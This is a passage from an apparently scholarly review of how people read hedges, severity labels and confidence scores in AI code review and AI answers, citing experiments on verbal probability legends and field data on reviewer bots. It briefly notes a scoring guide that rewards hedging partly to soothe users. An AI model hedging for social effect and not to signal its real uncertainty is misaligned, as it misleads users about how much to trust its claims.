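Leaning this way makes sense for someone who has to act on a single number, but it is a mistake for someone who then multiplies that number, p, by the loss, L. L already includes the harm of missing a fault, so p should be the average of the plausible values (50% here) whatever the stakes.

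This account doesn't easily explain the 295 people who took "possibly" to express doubt about both illnesses. They had as much reason to fear deafness as everyone else, yet they didn't read "possibly" as a higher probability for it. However, people who give the same number for both illnesses may also tend to give the same explanation for both, so the comparison isn't decisive.

### Later tests

Clelland (2022), in *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension*, looked for the same pattern with words for quantity. In one experiment, a doctor told 673 people that "a few", "some", "many" or "most" people suffer a side effect after taking a drug. The side effect was insomnia for some participants and deafness for others. More people thought the doctor was being tactful when the side effect was deafness (39.5%) than when it was insomnia (30.8%), but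 the difference between the two groups' estimates of the side effect's likelihood narrowly missed statistical significance.

The lack of a detectable rise in the estimates is only weak evidence against the politeness account, because the rise it predicts is small. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's study, people who took the hedge as tact gave estimates 14 to 19 points higher than people who took it as doubt. If the gap were similar here, an extra 8.7% of people taking the hedge as tact would raise the average by only 1.2 to 1.7 points, which an experiment of this size had little chance of detecting.

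The difference in how many people interpreted the hedge as tact was much smaller in Clelland's study than in the French study, possibly because each of Clelland's participants saw only one illness. The French participants saw deafness and insomnia together, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Like them, a programmer who reads a review with "Critical" and "Nit" comments in one list sees serious and minor problems together.

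Another of Clelland's experiments suggests that severity also affects how people interpret numerical probabilities. The 697 participants saw their chance of catching a disease on a trip written as a ratio, such as 1 in 7. On average, they overestimated the chance by about 19 percentage points when the disease was Ebola and 14 points when it was Lyme disease. The effect of severity (d = 0.24) was almost the same size as for "possibly" in the French study.

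An exact ratio leaves no doubt about which number the speaker meant, so the simple version of asymmetric loss predicts no difference. Politeness could still matter, because Clelland cites earlier work in which people suspected tact even when given exact percentages. But these participants were estimating their own risk, not what a speaker meant. Fear of Ebola may have made catching it seem more likely, which is close to Weber and Hilton's "worry effect".

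A politeness reading is accurate only if speakers actually soften bad news. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, noted that earlier research had largely assumed this. According to Clelland, their results show that speakers do state lower probabilities to be tactful. But *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty*, also a chapter of Clelland's thesis, found that people may not use hedges to be tactful. Participants wrote letters about a diagnosis to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were longer and had more words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but no more hedges such as "possibly" and "maybe". A patient who assumes that "possibly" was added to soften the news may often be wrong.

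Patt and Schrag's forecasters made bad news sound more likely. A forecaster's job is to warn the public, while a doctor talking to a patient also has to be kind. Listeners may adjust the stated likelihood downwards if they think the speaker is warning them, and upwards if they think the speaker is being kind.

### "Critical, possibly" from an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer could seem like either kind of speaker, or like neither. The accounts predict different readings of "possibly" by a programmer when the comment also includes the word "Critical". These predictions assume that critical and minor faults are equally common.

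| Account | What drives the reading | "Possibly" next to "Critical", compared with "Nit" |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | The reader thinks the AI is softening criticism | Higher, but only if the reader expects tact |
| Asymmetric loss | Missing a serious fault costs more than a needless check | Higher, whoever wrote the comment |
| Exaggeration | The reader thinks the AI overstates serious risks | Lower |

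The prediction that readers take a hedge as politeness looks weak, particularly when the objection has a severity label. A reviewer who wanted to spare the programmer's feelings would probably not have written "Critical". Since nothing else in the comment is gentle, a reader may conclude that "possibly" expresses doubt. Readers have more reason to take the hedge as tact when polite prose obscures the severity, as it does in many AI reviews of papers.

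In code, too, the most harmful faults are not always the most embarrassing. A critical security flaw can be so subtle that nobody would blame its author, while a trivial slip can be humiliating. If politeness explains how people read a hedge, the reading should depend on how embarrassing the fault is. If asymmetric loss explains it, the reading should depend on the harm. A test could place the same critical flaw either in the programmer's own code or in an outside library that the program uses. If the damage is the same, asymmetric loss predicts the same reading in both places, while politeness predicts a higher reading for the programmer's own code.

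The exaggeration account may fit experienced users best. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, AI reviewers flagged far too many concerns as decisive. An author who has seen several false alarms has good reason to discount the next warning, including its confidence word.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people read an AI's hedges as tact, so applying the politeness account to AI reviewers is an inference. The closest experiments test whether people look for unstated meaning in a machine's messages at all. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 people that ChatGPT was sending them one-word clues to pick out an object. The clue might be "red" when the choices included a red square and a red circle. The sender could have said "circle" but had no word for "square", so a cooperative sender who said "red" probably meant the square.

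People gave the intended object an average probability of 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two. In an earlier study with the same game, the figure was 71% when people thought the sender was an adult and 57% when they thought it was a 4-year-old. Yet the participants rated ChatGPT's ability to reason this way very highly. They seem to have doubted that it would cooperate, and people who doubt that may also be slow to assume that an AI is being tactful.

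Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, found a more encouraging result. In the study, 114 people monitored four simulated drones, and some participants had a voice assistant that left out details they were expected to know. It might say "battery low" without naming the drone. People understood these short alerts almost as reliably as full ones. But they only had to fill in a missing fact from what they already knew, whereas a reader who interprets a hedge as tact has to believe that the machine has a reason to spare their feelings.

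If developers reward models for sounding considerate, users may be partly right to suspect that a hedge is tact. A scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives up to 4 points for hedging because it "reduces the counterpart's urge to argue". The guide gives no credit for filler that doesn't limit the certainty of a claim, but a model trained to score well on it could still learn to hedge partly for social effect.

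The mixture calculation gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of programmers take an AI reviewer's "possibly" as tact when the fault is minor, and 20% do when it is critical (both figures are invented). Suppose also that taking the word as tact rather than doubt adds 17 points to a programmer's reading, which is about the middle of the range in the French study. The average reading would then be only 1.7 points higher for the critical fault, but the reading of a programmer who switches from doubt to tact would rise by the full 17.

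## How labels change what users do

A programmer who takes "possibly" to mean a 40% chance might fix the code straight away, check the objection first, or ignore it. Researchers can only find out which by recording what people do after reading a hedge. Most experiments of this kind used an AI's answers to questions, not its objections to someone's work. Field studies of AI code review cover real objections but rarely take their labels into account.

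### Hedged answers to medical questions

In an early experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues (a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied AI peer review) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Participants could use any source, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions.

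In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
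|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with the AI that never hedged. People without AI did best, probably because they looked things up. They reported using their own internet search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never hedged.

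Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Kim, Liao and colleagues separated the two in an exploratory analysis. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Answers shown | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, from an AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
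| Plain, from an AI that sometimes used impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| With an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| Plain, from an AI that sometimes used first-person hedges | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| With a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones by the hedges alone, so the extra doubt must have led some of them to check the answer more closely or look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

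First-person hedges may also have made people warier of unhedged answers. People who saw these hedges accepted 56.4% of wrong unhedged answers, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Their overall accuracy was almost the same for hedged answers (75.7%) as for unhedged ones (73.6%). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using an AI that hedges some of its answers, regardless of which ones. Impersonal hedges did not make people warier of unhedged answers, but each group had fewer than 100 people, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

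Hedges helped in this experiment partly because the AI was wrong so often. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted to impersonal hedges in the same way, hedging every answer would lower users' accuracy from 89% (0.9 × 94.8% + 0.1 × 32.8%) to 80% (0.9 × 83.1% + 0.1 × 48.0%).

Kim, Liao and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI expressed uncertainty. Most (102) said it couldn't answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Ten blamed the difficulty of the question, five thought the AI wanted them to check for themselves, and three thought it hedged whenever an internal score fell below some level. A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability, protecting its credibility or seeming more human.

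None of the reported explanations involved politeness, but there was little reason to suspect tact because an answer to a medical question doesn't criticise anyone. The liability explanation could matter more for code review. A programmer who thinks "possibly" is there to protect the tool's maker will learn nothing from it about whether the bug is real.

### What people think "confidence" refers to

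Some tools print the word "confidence" next to a label or a number. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about what they thought the word meant. Some said it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

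These readings call for different actions. Suppose an AI reviewer reports a bug with 85% confidence:

- If 85% is the chance that the bug is real, there is a 15% chance that the programmer would be fixing nothing.
- If 85% of the comment is right, the bug is probably real, but the explanation or the suggested repair may contain a mistake.
- If the tool has already verified the bug, the programmer can go straight to the repair.

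Only the first reading provides the probability p required by the rule for checking an objection. Someone who accepts an objection without checking it risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × W, where W is the work wasted if the objection is wrong. With p = 0.85 and a 10-hour repair, that loss is 1.5 hours, so a 1-hour check is worthwhile, but someone who thinks "85%" means "verified" would skip it.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of the following:

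- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing its sources
- icons showing its sources and a sentence that expressed high or low confidence
- nothing extra

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low confidence at 3.62, which is still above the middle of the scale. The gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence marking affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and neither had much effect.

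The format made little difference to how much people trusted an answer. They trusted answers with a percentage slightly less than those with a confidence label (d = 0.13) or source icons (d = 0.16). Most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages because percentages seemed more exact.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed significantly between the formats, but it was much higher for right answers than for wrong ones (d = 1.94). On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong.

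Programmers who run a test or try a repair often find out in a similar way whether an objection was right. The label could still affect whether they look into the objection, and someone who dismisses it because of its label may never learn that it was right. Warren and colleagues measured opinions, though, so their experiment doesn't show how many people would have checked an answer. In their separate survey of 1,000 AI users, people were much more likely to verify an answer by looking online or reading the AI's sources than by asking the chatbot how confident it was, which was one of the least common methods.

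### Doubt about parts of an answer

A single confidence label covers a whole objection, even if the AI is confident that a fault exists but uncertain about its cause. Labelling each part separately seems better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, who answered challenging medical questions with help from a model that was right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw shading on the words the model was less confident about.

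Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% when they saw no uncertainty information). Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but they reduced checking. People with the diagram clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. People with the diagram were also less sure of their own final answers. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%.

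One participant who saw the diagram didn't check because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". An AI reviewer that scores each step of its argument could have the same effect by making an objection look already checked. But the study's displays differed in more than how finely they marked uncertainty. The diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer, and the scores in each display came from different methods. The drop in checking may be due to the diagram more than to the scores.

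Explanations can raise users' confidence even without a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate.

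Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write versions that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the model's, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions so that the models' confidence varied widely. The models were older and answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, so people had plenty of room to overestimate their accuracy.

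In code review, long comments may be less effective. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers and found that programmers were less likely to act on long, complex ones. This is compatible with the experimental result, because participants in an experiment are paid to read the explanation, while a busy programmer can skip it. A long comment might convince more of the people who finish it, but many others might not finish it.

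### Warnings about the whole tool

Some tools, such as the proof checker Proofreader, carry a general warning instead of labelling how doubtful each objection is. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards about specific risks of using AI for health information. The cards moderately lowered the 500 participants' trust (d = 0.45) but didn't make them more confident overall about when to rely on AI. That confidence was higher with the cards than with the disclaimer among people who knew more about AI, and lower among people who were less fond of analytical thinking.

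A warning that applies equally to everything the tool produces gives a reader a reason to doubt all 20 comments on a pull request but doesn't help them choose which to check.

Advice tied to a particular passage may be more useful. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that picks out doubtful parts of a long AI answer, ranks them, explains the doubt and suggests what to do next. In a test, 18 people checked answers more efficiently with it than with simple confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. Because the system combined explanations, ranking and suggestions, the test can't show which of them helped.

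### When a hedge on an objection helps

Dismissing a correct AI objection leaves a flaw in the work, while accepting a wrong one wastes time on a needless repair and sometimes damages code that was fine. One developer interviewed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) described AI comments that made no sense but sounded plausible enough for people to change the code and "introduce problems".

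A hedge that makes people accept fewer objections of both kinds reduces the first mistake and increases the second. Whether it helps overall depends on how often such objections are right and how much each mistake costs. Let v be the validity rate, W the loss from accepting a wrong objection and L the loss from dismissing a right one. If the hedge cuts acceptance of wrong objections by a and of right ones by b, it helps when

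(1 − v) × a × W > v × b × L

In the medical experiment, impersonal hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 percentage points and of right answers by 11.7. These figures serve as rough values for a and b. The table shows the result for 100 objections, assuming that programmers react to "possibly" in the same way, that a needless repair wastes 1 hour, and that a missed flaw wastes 10.

| Validity rate | Needless repairs avoided | Real flaws missed because of the hedge | Hours saved | Hours lost |
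|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.7 | 1.2 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| 30% | 10.6 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 35.1 |
| 60% | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 70.2 |

With the two mistakes weighted this way, the hedge helps only if fewer than about 12% of the objections are right. If both mistakes are equally bad, it helps if fewer than about 57% are right. A tool that has already filtered out most false alarms could therefore do harm by hedging the objections that remain, particularly when the flaws are serious.

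This calculation assumes that readers either accept an objection or dismiss it. A hedge could instead prompt them to check it, as it did for some people in the medical experiment. If the check shows whether the objection is right, the only downside of the hedge is the time spent checking. But participants in that experiment had to answer yes or no even if they doubted the AI, whereas a programmer who doubts an objection can leave the code alone. The same hedge may therefore lead to more dismissals and fewer checks in code review than it did in the experiment, though nobody seems to have tested this.

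A severity word such as "Critical" presumably has the opposite effect, making people accept more objections, both right and wrong. The word helps if the benefit of fixing more real flaws outweighs the harm of making more needless repairs. If the tool labels too many objections "Critical", as AI reviewers of papers treated too many concerns as decisive, needless repairs will offset more of that benefit.

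Readers can also rely too much on the absence of an objection, and no label can help with a flaw that the AI reviewer didn't mention. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

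### What programmers do with AI comments

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined how programmers replied to CodeRabbit's comments in 239 public software projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Programmers accepted 36.4% of 31,073 comments and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% started a discussion among the humans. GPT-5.1 classified nearly all the replies, and its classifications matched the researchers' fairly well on a sample they classified by hand (κ = 0.74).

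The 36.4% acceptance rate covers only the 31,073 comments that drew a reply, about 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit made. It leaves out programmers who fixed a bug or ignored a comment without replying. The acceptance rate across all comments would be about 3% if programmers acted on none of the unanswered ones, and about 94% if they acted on all of them.

Data from Cynthia and colleagues suggest that people usually reject comments without replying. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 (7%) had received a reply. Programmers had addressed about 71% of comments, excluding those that an AI had resolved. The researchers counted a comment as addressed if someone had marked its thread as resolved or had written that the problem was fixed.

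A resolved thread is weak evidence of a repair, though. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a thread and repairing the fault. A programmer may close a thread because the objection was wrong, or just to tidy the page. The same caution applies to the paper's example of a company where people resolved 73.8% of automated comments. The gap between 36% and 74% may reflect differences in how researchers count more than differences in the quality of the AI reviewers.

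Cynthia and colleagues found that a code suggestion was the best predictor of whether someone would resolve a comment. This makes sense because a ready-made edit takes less work to apply and shows exactly what change the AI reviewer is suggesting. It also makes it easier to accept a wrong objection without much thought. Resolution rates go up in both cases, so they can't separate these effects.

How often users act on comments also varies with their experience. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 16% of valid comments on the code of newcomers to a project led to changes, compared with 3.3% for the most experienced contributors. Newcomers may accept too much, experts may dismiss too much, or experts' code may contain fewer faults worth fixing. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to judge independently which comments were right.

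### Wrong objections and unwanted ones

Lin and colleagues also classified the reasons for the 17,500 rejections.

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The fault didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The programmer had chosen a simpler or weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The programmer preferred a different style | 18.3% |
| The matter was outside the purpose of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

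In more than half of the rejections, the programmer didn't deny that the fault existed. In one case, the AI reviewer asked for error handling in a new function, and the programmer answered that none was intended "during this prototype phase". The reviewer was right, but ignoring the objection did little harm for the time being. A stronger confidence word would have made no difference, because the programmer didn't doubt that the error handling was missing.

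Rejection rates are a poor measure of whether comments are valid. Of the comments that drew a reply, programmers rejected about 24% as false alarms, far below the overall rejection rate of 56.3%. Even the 24% relies on the programmers' own judgment. Some may have dismissed real bugs, which would be underreliance, and the study had no independent check for this.

A severity label doesn't guarantee that people will accept an objection. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a program would keep requesting new pages of data forever, and marked the comment "Potential issue" and "Critical". The programmer replied that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop would end. "Critical" described the harm an endless loop would do, but the programmer disputed that the loop was endless.

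Lin and colleagues split the results by type of concern but not by severity label. The closest they come to comparing severity is comparing concerns about functional faults, which can make a program fail, with concerns about how easy the code is to maintain. Programmers rejected almost the same share of each (56.2% and 56.7%), but for different reasons. They called 35.1% of the functional concerns invalid, compared with 25.1% of the maintenance concerns. The maintenance concerns clashed more often with how the programmers liked to work (31.6%, compared with 21.1%).

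If programmers pay more attention to serious faults, they would probably reject fewer functional objections. The figures don't rule out this extra attention, because the functional objections were also wrong more often, which could cancel out its effect. A comparison of "Critical" and "Nit" comments would have the same problem unless it reported how often each kind was right, as well as how often people accepted it.

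No published study seems to break down acceptance by severity or confidence label. A first count would be easy to make for tools that print their labels in the comments, as CodeRabbit does. Checking whether a sample of those comments was correct would take far more work.

### When false alarms teach people to ignore a label

Learned discounting means trusting a label less after it has led to false alarms. This is sensible as long as users' trust matches how often critiques with that label are valid. It becomes a problem when users discount the label more than the evidence justifies, or keep discounting it after the tool has improved.

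The nearest field evidence is a study by Newman and colleagues, in which one developer expected colleagues to ignore their company's review bot because its early versions had been "super noisy". In the survey, 42% of those who answered said AI comments were nitpicking at least half the time, and 35% said they were inaccurate that often. When asked about AI comments on other people's code, 45% said the code's authors failed to engage with the comments at least half the time.

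Of the 1,202 reviewers who said how they responded to AI comments on pull requests, 89% had checked whether comments were valid or relevant, and only 4% mostly ignored them. Authors seem quicker to ignore the bot, perhaps because they usually want to get the code merged, while reviewers are there to judge it. The survey didn't ask about labels, so it can't show whether people discount a noisy label or the whole tool.

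How quickly should someone give up on a label? Suppose a programmer starts out trusting "Critical" as if 8 of the last 10 such comments had been right. After n false alarms in a row, their estimate of p is

8 / (10 + n)

If a check takes 1 hour and a missed fault would lose the programmer 2 hours, checking makes sense only while p, the chance that the warning is correct, is above 50%. The programmer's estimate of p falls below that with the seventh false alarm. If a missed fault would lose them 10 hours, the threshold is only 10%, and the estimate takes 71 false alarms in a row to fall that far. A programmer who keeps a separate tally for each label should therefore be far more patient with serious warnings than with trivial ones.

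People may judge the tool as a whole rather than each label separately. If so, a run of pointless "Nit" comments will reduce the attention they give to "Critical" ones. The medical experiment offers a hint of this kind of carryover, since first-person hedges seemed to make people more careful with answers without hedges too. The extra care was helpful there because the AI was wrong half the time.

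Learning that one answer was wrong can also sharply reduce trust. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, it cut trust by 1.42 points on a five-point scale. Participants had seen only that answer from the chatbot, so a large drop was reasonable. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell slightly more for answers marked high-confidence (0.57 points) than for those marked low-confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors more harshly, but participants had also trusted the high-confidence answers more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall.

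A programmer who ignores every "Critical" comment won't learn whether the label has become more accurate. If it was right 20% of the time last year and is right 80% of the time now, they will go on believing the old figure. Lin and colleagues found that, among CodeRabbit comments that drew a reply, the share that programmers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Anyone who gave up on the tool in 2023 would have had no reason to notice.

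When a colleague endorses an AI comment, the author learns that a person has looked at the objection and thinks it deserves attention. The AI reviewer's own label can't provide that evidence. Newman and colleagues found that 51% of the reviewers they surveyed had endorsed or expanded on useful AI comments, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones.

An experiment could test learned discounting by having two groups of programmers review code with the same tool. In the first 40 comments, the "Critical" label would be right 80% of the time for one group and 20% for the other. Both groups would then see the same second set of comments. If the 20% group checked fewer "Critical" comments in that set than the 80% group but just as many "Nit" comments, its members would be discounting the label, whereas checking fewer of both would mean they were discounting the tool.

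## Whether definitions and numbers bring readings closer to what was meant

People read "likely" as anything from 55% to 90%. To reduce misunderstanding, a toolmaker could publish a definition, print a number beside the word, replace the word with a number, or translate it into each reader's own vocabulary. Psychologists have tested all four remedies, mostly on climate and international security forecasts, but apparently not on AI critiques.

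### Overlapping and separate ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes numerical ranges for its confidence words. Britain's Defence Intelligence does the same, as do the American intelligence agencies in a standard called Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists all three sets of ranges.

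| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 | Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Very unlikely (British: highly unlikely) | Under 10% | 5–20% | Under 10% |

Under the IPCC's legend, an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", because "likely" has no upper limit. A reader could easily assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" starts. ICD 203 has separate ranges, but neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so an analyst could call a chance of exactly 80% either "likely" or "very likely". The British legend has gaps between its ranges, and Dhami (2018) points out in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* that it has no phrase for a chance of 11% to 14%.

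The legends also contradict one another. The IPCC's range for "very likely" does not overlap with Defence Intelligence's, and "unlikely" means at most 20% in the British legend but at least 20% in the American one. A programmer who uses several review tools could have the same problem if each tool had its own legend.

Readers interpret the IPCC's probability words differently than intended even when they can look up the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people what probabilities the IPCC's authors had in mind in 13 sentences from its 2007 report. One group saw only the words, another could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word. The share of readers' best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges was 53% when the sentences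 had no numbers and 41% when they did. Being able to look up the definitions helped only slightly.

Participants erred towards 50%. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers in the sentence and 17% with them, both well above the official limit of 10%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same pattern in a later survey in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Printing the range in the sentence raised the share of estimates that matched the legend from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". Agreement roughly doubled, but about two thirds of estimates still fell outside the printed range.

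### Where the reader sees the numbers

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues compared four ways of presenting ICD 203's probability words. They gave 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight statements from American intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the full legend, and a third could hover over a word to see its numerical range in a tooltip. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

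For each statement, participants gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the authors meant. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = width of the shared part / width from the lowest to the highest of all four limits

If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points of a combined span of 19, so the overlap is 53%.

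| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the legend | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets helped far more than the other formats, partly because many people given a link or tooltip never looked at the numbers. Only 47% of those with a link clicked it even once, and 46% of those with a tooltip said they had used it. Overlap was higher among the people who did look (44% for the link and 49% for the tooltip), but still well below the 66% for brackets. Even those who clicked the link did so for an average of only two of the eight statements.

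This is discouraging for tools that define their labels on a documentation page. The participants were told to use the legend and had nothing else to do, so a programmer with 20 comments to get through will probably check the definitions less often than they did.

The 82% may exaggerate how much brackets would help in practice. Participants were asked what the authors meant, and those in the brackets group could answer by copying the numbers from the sentence. Someone who copies "55–80%" may still think the authors are wrong, and the experiment didn't measure what anyone would do about the forecast.

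Agreement was much better than in the IPCC studies. When people saw only words, 59% of best estimates matched ICD 203's ranges, compared with 21% for the IPCC's ranges in an earlier survey that Wintle and colleagues cite. Putting the numbers in the text added 23 points in Wintle and colleagues' study but only 9 in the earlier survey. They suggest that separate ranges, like ICD 203's, are less confusing than overlapping ones, like the IPCC's. That might explain why the numbers helped more in their study, but it can't explain the difference between the groups who saw only words, because neither group saw any ranges. Part of that difference must come from the statements, the participants, or ICD 203's ranges being closer to what people already think the words mean.

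A toolmaker who prefers open-ended ranges can at least print both ends. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's readings of "likely" stayed further from 50% when the range was written as "66–100%" than when it was written as "> 66%".

Readers interpreted negative words less consistently than positive ones. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the 2009 data in *Never Say "Not"* and also found that negative wording made readings worse. An AI reviewer would probably do better to write "likely a real bug" than "unlikely to be a false alarm".

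### Fitting the legend to its readers

Committees usually write legends from their own sense of what the words mean. Ho and colleagues instead derived one from readers' judgments. They collected membership functions, the curves that show how well each probability fits a word, and averaged them across people. They then assigned each probability to the word with the highest average score. For example, if 30% scored 0.6 for "unlikely" and 0.2 for "likely", it would be assigned to "unlikely".

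They built one such legend from the answers of about 340 Americans and tested it on people in Britain and Australia who had read the IPCC's sentences. In the British sample, 50% of best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 27% for the IPCC's own, even though participants could consult the IPCC's legend and had never seen the new one. A second legend, built from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, matched 79% of the readings of 27 British analysts, compared with 53% for the official American legend and 56% for the British one.

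Some of this improvement comes simply from using wider ranges. The climate study's new range for "very likely" was 75% to 100%, two and a half times as wide as the IPCC's, and a wider range will include more readings whatever people think the word means. The new range for "likely", 40% to 75%, even includes chances below one half. A legend with ranges this wide can match readers' interpretations well but give them little information about the probability meant.

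How people usually read extreme words is also a poor basis for defining them. Average readings of "almost certainly" and "almost no chance" lean towards the middle of the scale, so Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for very narrow ranges, such as 0% to 1%. Security tools may need such words, since a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw can be worth checking.

### Words, numbers or both

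If the bracketed numbers convey most of the meaning, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021). They showed 1,202 people a NATO legend in which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. The participants then read one forecast about a group of 1,000 displaced civilians and estimated the probability the analyst meant. The results below are for people who saw the full legend.

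| Format of the forecast | Average agreement between ranges | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Best estimates of 49% to 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| "Likely", with "60% - 90%" | 72% | 69% | 9% |
| "60% - 90%" | 75% | 69% | 6% |

(Agreement here is the share of a reader's own range that lies inside NATO's. Unlike Wintle and colleagues' measure, it doesn't penalise a reader for being more precise than the legend.)

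Numbers alone did as well as words and numbers together. With words alone, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, although everyone had seen the legend moments earlier. Mandel and Irwin also gave some people a legend that ranked the words without giving numbers. Their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of people who saw the full legend, so giving numbers only in the legend had helped little.

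About 11% of the people who saw only words answered 50% and also gave 50% as the lowest and highest possible values. Mandel and Irwin suggest that these people may not be able to turn a probability word into a number. But the forecast said that "half of these civilians" would survive (or die), and readers with no other number to go on may have taken 50% from that phrase. If so, the experiment exaggerates how badly words convey probability.

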